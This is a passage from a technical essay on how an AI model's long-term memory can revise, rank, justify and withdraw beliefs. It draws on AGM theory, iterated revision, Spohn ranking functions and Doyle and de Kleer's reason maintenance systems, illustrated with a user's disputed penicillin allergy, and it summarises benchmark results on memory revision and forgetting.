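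*Severe withdrawal*, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied as a way to avoid the Recovery postulate, is a seemingly simpler rule that compares $p$ with $q$ directly and keeps $q$ whenever $p < q$. Its drawback is that in any pair of beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. If Ana's diet is more entrenched than her allergy, an assistant that stops believing she is vegetarian also forgets the allergy. A memory system would make this mistake if it scored every entry and, on deleting one, also deleted everything with an equal or lower score.

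### Revising more than once

A ranking determines what the assistant believes after one revision, but an assistant that revises its beliefs over months of conversation also needs a new ranking for each later revision. The basic theory doesn't supply one, a criticism the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made in 1988, as *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (2013) recounts.

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision. In the table, $K \ast p \ast q$ means revising $K$ by $p$ and then by $q$.

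| Postulate | In symbols | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If $q$ implies $p$, then $K \ast p \ast q = K \ast q$ | Hearing "I'm vegetarian" and then "I'm vegan" gives the same beliefs as hearing only "I'm vegan" |
| DP2 | If $q$ implies $\neg p$, then $K \ast p \ast q = K \ast q$ | Accepting "allergic" and then "not allergic" gives the same beliefs as accepting only "not allergic" |
| DP3 | If $p \in K \ast q$, then $p \in K \ast p \ast q$ | If the letter alone would convince the assistant that Ana took a test, it still does so after Ana has said she took one |
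| DP4 | If $\neg p \notin K \ast q$, then $\neg p \notin K \ast p \ast q$ | If the letter alone leaves open whether Ana is vegetarian, her having said so earlier can't make the assistant conclude that she isn't |

Revising by $p$ keeps the order among the worlds where $p$ is true and the order among those where it is false. It can change how the two groups rank against each other, but only in favour of the worlds where $p$ is true.

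DP2 can make the assistant discard too much when it stores several claims as one. Suppose it accepts "Ana is vegetarian and allergic to penicillin" as one claim. The letter contradicts the combined claim, so DP2 requires the assistant to end up as if Ana had said neither thing, and it loses the information that she is vegetarian. This is a reason to split a message into separate claims before revising.

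Even with separate claims, methods that satisfy all four postulates can disagree. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, compare three:

- *Natural revision* takes the most plausible worlds where the new claim is true, moves them to the front and leaves the rest of the order alone.
- *Lexicographic revision* puts every world where the new claim is true ahead of every world where it is false.
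- *Restrained revision*, which Booth and Meyer introduced, does the same as natural revision but also breaks any ties among the remaining worlds in favour of the new claim.

Suppose the assistant starts with no beliefs about Ana and accepts four claims in order. She says that she got a rash when she took penicillin as a child, that if she got a rash she must be allergic, and that she is vegetarian. Then she uploads the letter, and the assistant accepts that she is not allergic. It can no longer believe both the claim about the rash and the rule that a rash means she is allergic, but her diet is unrelated to this conflict.

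| Method | Non-allergic worlds before the letter, most plausible first | Beliefs after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Rash, with either diet; then no rash, with either diet | She had the rash; no view on her diet |
| Lexicographic | No rash, vegetarian; rash, vegetarian; no rash, not vegetarian; rash, not vegetarian | She never had the rash; she is vegetarian |
| Restrained | Rash, vegetarian; rash, not vegetarian; no rash, vegetarian; no rash, not vegetarian | She had the rash; she is vegetarian |

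Under natural revision, the assistant stops believing that Ana is vegetarian after a letter says she isn't allergic to penicillin. When she mentioned her diet, the assistant moved only the most plausible vegetarian world to the front of its ranking, and in that world she was allergic. Her remark didn't change how the non-allergic worlds ranked against each other. In a similar example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees what looks like a red bird, hears from an expert that it isn't a bird, and stops believing that it is red. Booth and Meyer exclude natural revision by requiring a newly learned claim to survive the next revision if that revision alone would not have ruled it out.

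Under lexicographic revision, the assistant keeps its belief about Ana's diet but concludes that she never had the rash. She stated the rule after she described the rash, so the rule takes priority, even though she remembers the rash and was only guessing about what it meant. Booth and Meyer make the same objection using the example of a tourist who clearly sees a red creature, hears from a local that any red creature there is a bird, and then sees that the creature isn't a bird. The tourist should give up the local's rule and still believe that the creature is red.

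Restrained revision gets both cases right, but it has a counterexample too. Suppose a detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence against John, followed by persuasive evidence against Mary. Under restrained revision, the detective concludes that Mary did it and John didn't. Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both did, which is the result lexicographic revision gives.

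The tourist and detective cases seem to differ in how well supported the oldest belief was. The tourist had seen the red creature, whereas the detective may only have assumed that there was one murderer. None of the three methods accounts for this, because they use the order of the claims but not the support for them.

### Numbers for strength

Spohn's *ranking functions* represent how strongly an agent holds each belief. A ranking function $\kappa$ gives each world a whole number, with at least one world at 0. The rank of a claim, $\kappa(p)$, is the lowest rank of any world where it is true, and the agent believes $p$ when $\kappa(\neg p) > 0$. The higher $\kappa(\neg p)$ is, the more firmly the agent believes $p$.

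*Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) discusses Spohn's rule for accepting $p$ with a chosen firmness $n$:

$$\kappa_{p,n}(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } w \\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\neg p) + n & \text{if } p \text{ is false in } w \end{cases}$$

The rule shifts the ranks of the worlds where $p$ is true so that the most plausible of them has rank 0, and shifts the ranks of the other worlds so that the most plausible of them has rank $n$. The differences in rank within each group stay the same.

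Suppose the assistant accepts the rash with firmness 3, the rule about rashes with firmness 1, Ana's diet with firmness 5 and the letter's result with firmness 4. Just before the letter, the most plausible world in which Ana has no allergy but had the rash has rank 1, because it violates only the rule. The most plausible one in which she has no allergy and had no rash has rank 3. The assistant therefore keeps its belief in the rash and gives up the rule, as it should. If the firmness values for the rash and the rule were swapped, it would conclude that she never had the rash. If they were equal, it would have no view on either. It keeps its belief about her diet in all three cases.

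Spohn's rule also lets the assistant undo a revision. If the letter turns out to belong to another patient, the assistant can accept the allergy again with its old firmness of 1. This restores every rank exactly if nothing else has changed. The other three methods can't do this in general, because they discard the distances. However, the assistant must have recorded the old firmness, and it needs a source for firmness values.

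### Where the ranking could come from

*From Doyle to AGM* observes that AGM theory requires preferences among beliefs but gives limited guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. For Kumiho, the graph-based memory system, Park considers ranking beliefs by recency, by how many other beliefs depend on them, or by a model's confidence score, but finds none of these obviously right. He also suggests ranking factual claims by evidential support, the number of sources behind each one.

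Ranking beliefs by recency is the easiest method to implement, and it often works. If Ana says in March that she is vegetarian and in June that she eats fish again, the assistant should go with the June statement. Park objects that recency favours new beliefs regardless of their evidence, so a passing mention of the allergy would override the letter.

*FadeMem* (2026), a memory system that imitates human forgetting, shows how much the details matter. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the system multiplies the old one's strength by

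$$\exp\!\left(-\rho \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_i}{W_{\text{age}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)\right)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_i$ is the time between the two memories, $W_{\text{age}}$ is a fixed number of days, $\rho$ sets the strength of the effect, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The longer the gap, the more the formula weakens the old memory. But if Ana corrects herself a minute later, the gap is almost zero, the factor is almost 1, and the mistaken memory keeps nearly all its strength. Immediate corrections are among the most reliable, so they should weaken the old memory most.

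Tests can miss such problems if they contain few real conflicts. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared Nous, a system that adjusts the probability of each claim, with simply keeping the latest claim. The two did equally well on three conversations from LoCoMo, which has few such conflicts. On a benchmark of contradictions and outdated facts, Nous did better once it estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, such as signs of certainty or doubt. This would help when Ana says she "might" be allergic, but not when she says without any doubt that antibiotics cure colds.

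Ranking beliefs by evidential support suits factual claims better, but sources are hard to count. Ana's allergy might appear in a school form, a dentist's file and a hospital record, all copied from something her mother once said. A system that counted these as three sources instead of one could rank the mother's claim above the allergy test result.

Ranking beliefs by how many others depend on them has some basis in the original theory. Gärdenfors wanted agents to keep the beliefs that are most useful in inquiry, so a law of nature should outlast a single observation. Giving up a belief that many others depend on is also disruptive. But in a store of personal claims, the number of dependents is a poor guide to truth. Suppose the assistant uses Ana's allergy to write the amoxicillin warning, then a note for her dentist, a packing list and a reminder to wear a medical bracelet. The allergy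 now has four dependents and the newly arrived letter has none, so the assistant would keep the allergy and reject the letter. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more the assistant builds on it, and the harder it becomes to remove under this ranking.

Ranking by frequency of use has the same effect. Each time the assistant retrieves the allergy to answer a question, the entry ranks higher, even though there is no new evidence that Ana has the allergy. *Belief Memory* (2026) uses the term *self-reinforcing error* for a related process, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and so generates observations that seem to confirm it. Frequency is a reasonable way to choose which memories to retrieve, since Ana probably wants help with topics she often raises, but it isn't a good way to judge which of two conflicting memories is true. A large number of dependents is a good reason to check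 a belief carefully and to review those dependents, but it isn't evidence for the belief.

Park notes that a model's confidence score depends on how well the model judges. The score can also reflect whether an inference is sound rather than whether its premise is true. A model might be very confident in the amoxicillin warning because it follows from the allergy, even though the user has no such allergy. And if the model scores a bare entry such as "User is allergic to penicillin", it can judge only by the wording.

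Using probabilities as the scores also creates a formal problem. If the assistant is 90% confident in Ana's diet and 90% confident in her allergy, and the two are independent, its confidence in both together is 81%. That is lower than its confidence in either, which violates Conjunctiveness. According to *Parallel Belief Revision* (2013), beliefs in Spohn's theory include everything they imply, whereas several highly probable claims can together imply an improbable one. A system can use probabilities to decide what to believe, but it can't use them unchanged as an entrenchment ordering.

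### Different rankings for different kinds of claim

Park's most useful suggestion is to choose the criterion by the kind of belief, ranking preferences by recency, facts by evidential support and inferences by confidence. Ana's latest statement about food would then take precedence over earlier ones, and the allergy test would outrank her memory of what she was told as a child. Confidence still seems the wrong criterion for the amoxicillin warning, since a well-reasoned inference from a false premise would score well.

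The suggestion also depends on labelling beliefs correctly. If Ana says "I don't eat gluten", she may be stating a preference or may have coeliac disease. An assistant that labels this as a preference could discard it when she mentions a sandwich she enjoyed.

Conflicts between different kinds of claim are harder still to resolve, because a date, a number of sources and a confidence score have no common scale. Park lists several ways to combine them, including applying the criteria in a fixed order of priority, adding them up with weights, and preferring a belief only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The last avoids arbitrary weights but leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked, so it doesn't provide the complete ordering that entrenchment requires.

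### Why a verified claim wins only by default

An obvious rule is to rank verified claims above user-asserted ones. Some systems use fixed priorities like this. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a system for groups of agents that ranks team memories above individual ones when they conflict. Among memories of the same type, it ranks those that are still valid first, and then the most recently maintained.

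A strict version of such a rule would fail if Ana's letter were six years old and she had reacted badly to penicillin last spring. The letter would be genuine and its result correct, but her own report would be better evidence of whether she is allergic now. The rule would also fail if Ana had uploaded her sister's letter by mistake, or if the test had been for a different drug.

In each case, the problem is in the inference from the document to the conclusion. To get from "the letter reports a negative result" to "Ana is not allergic", the assistant must also assume that the letter is about Ana, that the test was for penicillin, that it was accurate, and that nothing has changed since. The conclusion is only as well supported as the weakest of these premises, and some may have no support except that Ana uploaded the file. The assistant should therefore check the name, date and drug before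 letting the letter override her.

*CoreSense* (2026), a memory design for robots, includes checks of this kind. The robot checks whether a claim applies to the situation before comparing sources, then checks whether the claim is still current and whether other evidence supports or contradicts it. If the evidence is stale or incomplete, the robot observes again. If an important conflict remains, it either doesn't act or refers the decision to someone else. For an assistant, observing again could mean asking Ana when the test took place.

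When the evidence favours neither claim, a ranking function can rank them equally, which leaves the agent without a view. Many memory systems always choose one claim, but *MoM* (2026) can mark a new claim as an unresolved alternative to the current one and settle the conflict later. It also records where each displaced value came from and what it replaced, so a wrong choice can be undone. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, which tests whether a model detects the conflict, compares possible explanations and expresses no more certainty than the stored evidence supports. If Ana's letter had no name on it, a good answer would mention both the reported allergy and the negative test, and advise her to confirm the result before taking penicillin.

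### How well language models revise

In many memory systems, a language model makes some of these decisions. In *FadeMem*, for example, a model judges whether two memories contradict each other. If a system simply puts conflicting memories in the prompt, the model must do the whole revision.

An early test of this ability, *Belief Revision* (2024), introduced Belief-R, a set of about 2,000 reasoning problems. In some, a new premise should change an earlier conclusion, and in others it shouldn't. Belief-R measures a model's accuracy on each kind separately, which matters because a model that always changes its mind would do well on the first kind and fail the second. Park cites Belief-R as evidence that language models revise poorly.

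*AGM-Bench* tests the postulates more directly, by running seven leading models on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity. The scenarios cover Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation (unrelated beliefs stay stable), along with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

| What the scenarios tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Success and Consistency | All seven models satisfied both at high rates |
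| Inclusion and Preservation | The models systematically violated both |
| Repeated revision | The models kept information that had been retracted, and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect |
| Reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) | Better than standard chat models at a single revision, but their performance fell faster over repeated ones |

The high rate for Success means that models readily accept claims in the prompt, whether or not they are true. The failures under repeated revision are more worrying for memory. An assistant that made both kinds of error could keep warning Ana about penicillin after the letter and also forget that she is vegetarian. These are opposite mistakes, so instructing it to revise more or less readily would probably reduce one and increase the other.

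The two reasoning models date from early 2025, and current models may do much better. The scenarios are also synthetic, so performance on real conversations could be better or worse. Still, the results support keeping the ranking outside the model. Ordinary software can store a source, a date and a firmness for each claim and apply the same rule every time, while the model judges whether two claims conflict.

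## Recording the reasons for each belief

An assistant could store the source, date and firmness of every claim and still have no record that it inferred the amoxicillin warning from Ana's allergy. In 1979 Jon Doyle, a computer scientist then at MIT, described a program that records such inferences and called it a truth maintenance system. The program works out which claims still have support after something changes, but it never checks whether any claim is true. In *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, Doyle (1983) calls "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name.

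### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's program works alongside a *problem solver*, which draws the conclusions. In an assistant, the problem solver would be the language model. The program keeps a *node* for each claim and labels it IN if the assistant currently believes the claim and OUT if it doesn't. OUT does not mean false, so "Ana is allergic" and "Ana is not allergic" can both be OUT while Ana is unsure.

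Whenever the problem solver draws a conclusion, it gives the program a *justification* of the form $(I, O, c)$. The *in-list* $I$ contains the claims that must be IN for the conclusion $c$ to follow, and the *out-list* $O$ contains the claims that must be OUT. If both conditions hold, the justification is valid and $c$ is IN. If both lists are empty, $c$ is a *premise* and stays IN. An out-list lets the assistant believe something by default until a particular objection becomes IN.

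Before the clinic's letter arrives, the program might hold these nodes:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana said she is allergic to penicillin | Empty | Empty | IN |
| Amoxicillin is a penicillin | Empty | Empty | IN |
| Ana is mistaken about her allergy | No justification | No justification | OUT |
| Ana is allergic to penicillin | Ana said she is allergic | Ana is mistaken about her allergy | IN |
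| Ana should avoid amoxicillin | Ana is allergic; amoxicillin is a penicillin | Empty | IN |

Suppose Ana withdraws the allergy claim because she no longer knows where the story came from. The assistant removes the justification for "Ana is allergic", and that node goes OUT. The program then checks each justification that has this node in one of its lists. The warning "Ana should avoid amoxicillin" goes OUT too, because its only justification has failed. "Ana said she is allergic" stays IN, because she did say it. In the AGM examples, a store that held the warning as a separate entry kept it after removing the belief that Ana is allergic.

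Suppose a doctor had separately told Ana to avoid amoxicillin because of another medicine she takes. The warning would have a second justification, with the doctor's instruction in its in-list. When the allergy goes OUT, this justification is still valid, so the warning stays IN. But if the doctor gave the instruction only because Ana had mentioned the allergy, the allergy also belongs in that in-list. If it is left out, the program cannot detect the error, because it treats every claim as a symbol without meaning.

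A node that goes OUT because its support failed keeps its justifications. If Ana later finds a hospital record that confirms the allergy, the assistant adds a justification for "Ana is allergic", and the warning comes back IN without any new inference.

Doyle's program handles the earlier pharmacist example less well. The pharmacist doubted the warning itself, and AGM contraction had to remove either the allergy or the rule linking it to amoxicillin. The program contracts by removing every justification for the unwanted node, so it always drops the inference and keeps both premises, even when one is wrong.

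### Finding the assumption behind a conflict

When the letter arrives, the assistant adds "the letter reports a negative test" as a premise. From this it concludes "Ana is not allergic", and it puts "the letter does not apply to Ana" in the out-list of that conclusion's justification. "Ana is allergic" and "Ana is not allergic" are now both IN. The program doesn't detect the conflict until the problem solver creates a contradiction node with both claims in its in-list.

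The program then starts *dependency-directed backtracking*, following the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it. These assumptions are claims that are IN only because something in an out-list is OUT. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that older search programs undid their most recent choice, whether or not it had contributed to the conflict. If Ana had mentioned a new job just after uploading the letter, such a program might have dropped the job first.

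In Ana's case, the search finds two assumptions, that she is allergic and that she isn't. The program picks one to defeat by giving a justification to a node in its out-list. If it picks the allergy, the new justification is

$$(\{\text{Ana said she is allergic},\ \text{Ana is not allergic}\},\ \varnothing,\ \text{Ana is mistaken about her allergy})$$

"Ana is mistaken about her allergy" comes IN, so "Ana is allergic" goes OUT, and so do the warning and the contradiction. If the letter turns out to belong to another patient, "the letter does not apply to Ana" comes IN, and all these changes reverse.

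The records don't determine which assumption the assistant should give up. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a preference for assumptions that don't depend on other assumptions, and compares it to an entrenchment ordering. Here neither assumption depends on the other, so the assistant would still need some ranking to prefer the letter.

The backtracker also never removes premises. If the assistant had stored "User is allergic to penicillin" as a premise, as many memory systems in effect do, the only assumption behind the contradiction would be the one based on the letter, and the program would reject it. If the assistant had stored the letter's conclusion as a premise too, both claims would stay IN and the contradiction would remain. Attributed storage avoids both problems by making "Ana said she is allergic" the premise and leaving "Ana is allergic" open to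 defeat.

### Entries that justify each other

Suppose the assistant summarizes Ana's message about her allergy in March. In April it generates a profile from the summary. In May it rewrites the summary and cites the profile as its source. Ana then withdraws her message. The summary and the profile each still have the other as a source, so a program that kept every entry with at least one surviving source would keep both.

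Doyle's program avoids this by requiring *well-founded support*. Let $N$ be the set of nodes that are IN. For each node $n$ in $N$, it must be possible to list some nodes in a finite order $n_0, n_1, \dots, n_m = n$ so that every $n_i$ in the list has a justification $(I, O, n_i)$ with

$$I \subseteq \{n_0, \dots, n_{i-1}\} \quad \text{and} \quad O \cap N = \varnothing$$

Each node may rest only on nodes that come before it, so every list has to begin with a node that can be IN without relying on any other. While Ana's message is in the store, the order "message, summary, profile" meets this condition. Without the message, the summary and the profile each need the other, so neither can come first and both go OUT.

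The same condition allows circular justifications when something outside the circle also supports them. This is useful because many claims imply each other. "Ana is vegetarian" and "Ana eats no meat or fish" can justify each other as long as Ana has said at least one of them.

A belief can have well-founded support even if the premise it starts from doesn't deserve belief. If the assistant saved its own guess about Ana as a premise, the guess and everything that followed from it would pass the test. To break the circle between the summary and the profile, the system must also record that it took the allergy from the profile in May. Citing the profile as a whole would be too coarse, because the rest of the summary may have better support.

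Out-lists can allow more than one legal labelling. Suppose the assistant believes that penicillin caused Ana's childhood rash unless the infection did, and that the infection caused it unless penicillin did. Either cause can be IN, but not both, and the justifications give no reason to prefer one. According to Doyle, the program should choose the labelling that changes the fewest beliefs, but its algorithm only approximates this because the exact choice is hard to compute quickly. If a claim's only justification has the claim itself in its out-list and nothing in its in-list, no legal labelling exists, because the claim would have to be IN whenever it was OUT.

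### Holding several pictures of the user

Johan de Kleer worked on programs that diagnose faulty circuits. These programs have to compare incompatible explanations of a fault, but Doyle's system could examine only one at a time. So de Kleer's system replaces the single IN or OUT label with a description of every set of assumptions under which a claim holds.

An *environment* is a set of assumptions. A *nogood* is an environment that leads to a contradiction, and so does any larger environment that contains it. A node's *label* lists the smallest consistent environments from which the node follows. In Ana's case, let

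- $A$ be the assumption that Ana is right about her allergy,
- $B$ the assumption that the clinic's letter is accurate and about her, and
- $D$ the assumption that a note from her doctor is accurate and about her.

Suppose the letter and the doctor's note both say she has a bacterial infection, and the note tells her to avoid amoxicillin because of her other medicine. The set $\{A, B\}$ is a nogood.

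| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| Ana is allergic to penicillin | $\{A\}$ |
| Ana is not allergic to penicillin | $\{B\}$ |
| Ana should avoid amoxicillin | $\{A\}$, $\{D\}$ |
| Ana has a bacterial infection | $\{B\}$, $\{D\}$ |
| Ana needs an antibiotic other than amoxicillin | $\{D\}$ |

The last node follows from the two above it. To compute its label, the system combines each environment of one node with each environment of the other, which gives $\{A, B\}$, $\{A, D\}$, $\{B, D\}$ and $\{D\}$. It discards $\{A, B\}$ as a nogood, then discards $\{A, D\}$ and $\{B, D\}$ because they contain the smaller environment $\{D\}$. This leaves $\{D\}$, so the conclusion holds if the doctor's note is sound, regardless of who is right about the allergy.

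The assistant can now keep two complete pictures of Ana, $\{A, D\}$ and $\{B, D\}$. She is allergic in only one, but she should avoid amoxicillin in both, so the assistant can give that advice before settling which picture is right. Without the doctor's note, the two pictures would lead to different advice, so it would be worth asking Ana about her test. Her diet is the same in both because its label contains neither $A$ nor $B$.

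The system needs no separate check for circular support. If the summary and the profile support only each other, neither receives an environment, so both have empty labels. If the original message supplies an environment to the summary, the system passes it to the profile, and sending it back does not change the summary's label.

The drawback is that $n$ assumptions allow $2^n$ possible environments, which is over a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because small nogoods rule out most combinations and a label lists only the smallest environments that remain. He thought only a carefully constructed problem, or one with exponentially many solutions, would produce the worst case.

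Most claims about one user are compatible, so an assistant's memory, unlike a faulty circuit, has few nogoods to rule out combinations of sources. Unrelated claims each keep a short label, but the label for a general profile of the user could become very long. If the profile draws on 20 claims, each with two independent sources, its label must include all $2^{20}$ ways to choose one source for each claim. An assistant could avoid most of this growth by giving each sentence of the profile its own node.

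Retracting a justification is also awkward. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that the problem solver might withdraw. To withdraw the justification, the problem solver declares that assumption contradictory. Reversing the declaration can take a lot of computation, because removing a nogood can affect every label in the system. If Ana withdrew her allergy claim in March and repeated it in June, the assistant would do better to create a new assumption for the June statement than to reverse the March declaration.

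### Whether agents need to keep their reasons

Both systems reflect the *foundations* view, on which a rational agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the *coherence* view, an agent should keep a belief as long as it fits the agent's other beliefs, regardless of its origin, and should change its beliefs as little as possible when new information arrives. Researchers usually treat the AGM model as the formal version of the coherence view.

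The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people do not keep track of their reasons for believing things. Experiments had found that people rarely remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Gärdenfors (2011), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, an essay that first appeared in 1990, took up the argument and added, in a passage Doyle quotes, that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors thought the benefit was small, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification and most beliefs would keep their support anyway.

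Doyle replied that people might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it gives better results. This seems right for an assistant. One that shared the human habit of keeping a belief after its evidence has been discredited would keep Ana's amoxicillin warning after her negative test.

Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two approaches need. When every out-list is empty, relabelling takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that the justifications mention. With non-empty out-lists, the worst case in a typical system is exponential. But a standard way to store an entrenchment ordering can also take space exponential in the size of the belief base, and the ordering must change whenever the agent's reasons do if it is to reflect them. Doyle had no precise figure for the computation those changes require, so his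 comparison shows that the coherence view has no obvious computational advantage, but doesn't prove that it needs more computation.

#### Recovering reasons from a ranking

Gärdenfors also argued that separate records of reasons are unnecessary, because an entrenchment ordering can determine whether the assistant keeps the warning after giving up the belief about the allergy. He used Spohn's definition, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second.

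Doyle objected that this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. If Ana has both an allergy and a doctor's instruction, the agent can give up either one and still keep the warning, so neither counts as a reason for it. The ordering also puts every claim that the agent doesn't believe at the bottom, so it can't represent an inactive justification, such as the link from the allergy to the warning after both have gone OUT.

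Doyle suggested deriving the ranking from the justifications instead. Under his proposal, $p \le q$ if removing every justification for $q$ also makes $p$ go OUT. In the original version of Ana's case, removing the justification for the allergy also makes the warning go OUT, but removing the justification for the warning leaves the allergy IN. The warning therefore ranks below the allergy and, by the same reasoning, below "amoxicillin is a penicillin".

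This ordering breaks the entrenchment conditions, which require the conclusion of a valid inference to rank at least as high as its weakest premise. The two methods differ because Doyle's program can drop a conclusion while keeping all its premises, which a logically closed belief set can't do. To make the ordering respect logic, Doyle proposed adding a justification for every logical dependency among the claims, but the number of justifications would then grow very quickly.

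Later work weakened the link between the AGM model and the coherence view. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set. It attributes the problem to ignoring the difference between derived and non-derived beliefs, and suggests that justification depends on coherence among the non-derived ones. On this view, Ana's assistant would check whether her statements and the letter fit together. The warning's agreement with the allergy would add no support, since the assistant derived one from the other.

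Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, sought a formal theory that keeps coherence and minimal change but also takes earlier changes into account. Rott proposed representing a belief state as a function that takes a sequence of inputs. This gives the coherence view some information about where beliefs came from, but a sequence of inputs does not record which beliefs support which others. The division between theory and working programs also remains. *From Doyle to AGM* describes the early programs as feasible to run but short on systematic theory, and argues that they still hold useful lessons for anyone building an agent that revises its beliefs.

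### Whether holding a belief is a reason to keep it

*Epistemic conservatism* is the view that holding a belief is itself some reason to keep it. Its defenders cite cases of forgotten evidence. Someone who learned at school that $E = mc^2$ may have forgotten every argument for it, but it seems reasonable for them to keep believing it.

Critics think conservatism can treat a belief as better supported than it is. In an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, a detective knows that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime and has equally good evidence against each. If the detective heard the evidence against Lefty first and came to believe Lefty was guilty, conservatism seems to favour that belief merely because of the order in which the detective heard the evidence. Richard Foley objected that conservatism could make a belief rational even when the person has better reasons for its opposite.

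Kevin McCain's version answers both objections by making the support easy to defeat. A person loses the justification for a belief when they acquire better reasons for its opposite, or equally good reasons if the opposite fits their other beliefs at least as well. The detective should then suspend judgment. The view is plausible, but it means conservatism makes little difference wherever there is recorded evidence on both sides.

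Doyle showed that a reason maintenance system can include conservatism as a default justification for any belief $p$:

$$(\varnothing,\ \{p \text{ has been directly challenged}\},\ p)$$

If the assistant gave the amoxicillin warning this extra justification, the warning would survive Ana's negative test. The letter challenges the allergy but doesn't mention amoxicillin, so the default would still be valid. The word "directly" causes the problem, because derived claims usually lose their support when something else is challenged.

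Doyle also distinguishes this kind of conservatism from the principle of minimal change, under which an agent shouldn't give up two beliefs when giving up one is enough. His system is meant to follow that principle. Keeping Ana's diet when her allergy goes OUT is minimal change, and it doesn't require treating an entry's presence as evidence that the entry is true.

For an assistant, the argument from forgotten evidence depends on how reliably entries were added to memory. Most of the memories that Liu and Zhao audited had support somewhere in the conversation, but some had none. The presence of an entry is therefore some evidence that the conversation supported it, but weaker evidence that it is true. A conservative default is a good reason not to immediately delete an old entry with no recorded source. When the source is recorded, the default only allows the entry to remain after the source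 no longer supports it.

### Cheap storage and uncertain reasons

Gärdenfors's point about human memory doesn't carry over to software. If an assistant had 5,000 entries about Ana, with three 16-byte links each, the links would take up 240 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. His claim that people rarely withdraw justifications is also less reassuring for an assistant that keeps notes for years, because it will receive many corrections. Failing to carry through even one could affect medical advice.

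However, both Doyle and de Kleer assumed that the problem solver reports each inference and the premises it used. A language model produces a sentence about amoxicillin without reporting this. The sentence may depend on a stored allergy, something Ana said a minute ago, general medical knowledge, or all three. The system could ask the model to list its reasons, but the list might be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of what the model used. The memory systems that Liu and Zhao audited often cited messages that did not support the memory, even when other messages did.

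Mistakes in the links can make the assistant keep a belief it should drop or drop one it should keep. If it leaves the allergy out and records the warning as a premise, it keeps the warning even after the letter. If it adds Ana's diet to the in-list because both facts were in the same prompt, it drops the warning when she starts eating fish. The second mistake could be worse than keeping no links, because it removes a valid precaution for an irrelevant reason.

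Differences in wording cause trouble here, as they did in Kumiho. De Kleer calls it crucial for all forms of the same claim to share one node. Amoxil is a brand of amoxicillin, so "Don't suggest Amoxil to Ana" nearly repeats the existing warning. If the Amoxil warning has its own node with no link to the allergy, it stays IN after the letter arrives.

The assistant also can't list everything a conclusion depends on. The warning depends on amoxicillin being a penicillin, Ana still being allergic, and the person asking being Ana. It makes sense to record the premises that are likely to change or be wrong, and to rely on the model to know that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

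The human argument therefore doesn't apply to storage, but a similar argument applies to the work of identifying reasons correctly. This work is easiest when the assistant first writes an entry, because the relevant text is still in the prompt. Doyle also notes that recording reasons doesn't commit a system to acting on them every time, and describes a later design that uses them only when convenient. An assistant could act automatically on the links it has checked and use the rest to choose entries for review.

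Ordinary software can record those weaker links by logging which stored entries were in the prompt when the model wrote a new one. The log would include many entries the model didn't use, so it would be a poor basis for withdrawing claims automatically. But when the letter arrived, the assistant could start its review with the entries the model wrote while the allergy was in its prompt, instead of checking all 5,000.

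## Withdrawing a claim and what was built on it

Suppose that in June, before any test, Ana writes that she doesn't know where the penicillin story came from and asks the assistant not to treat it as a fact. This calls for a contraction, but by then the claim has spread through the assistant's memory.

| Entry in the store | Relation to the allergy claim | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
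| User is allergic to penicillin | The claim itself | Withdraw it |
| Medical profile: can't have penicillin-type antibiotics | Paraphrase inside a summary | Withdraw this line and keep the rest of the profile |
| In February, Ana said she is allergic to penicillin | Record of what she said | Keep it, and add that she withdrew the claim in June |
| User should avoid amoxicillin | Derived from the claim | Mark it as unsettled, and check before relying on it |
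| User is vegetarian | None | Leave it alone |

The amoxicillin warning no longer has a basis, but nobody has shown that the drug is safe for Ana. If the assistant simply deleted the warning, a later answer might recommend amoxicillin. As with the original claim, it is therefore important to withdraw a derived claim without asserting its opposite.

### Finding every version of the claim

Many memory systems don't act on requests to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests, spread across 50 long synthetic dialogues. No system completed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most completed none. The standard is strict, because the system must also withstand five kinds of trick question, learn similar facts afterwards and keep unrelated ones. But Mem0, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, passed even the direct questions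 about facts it had been asked to forget only 8.5% of the time. In most systems the request changed nothing in the store. A system that can't delete memories saves "please forget my address" as just another message.

Some systems deleted too much. On the same model, LangMem had the best forgetting score of the six (38%) but scored only 20% on questions about unrelated facts. It even deleted a street address that no request mentioned.

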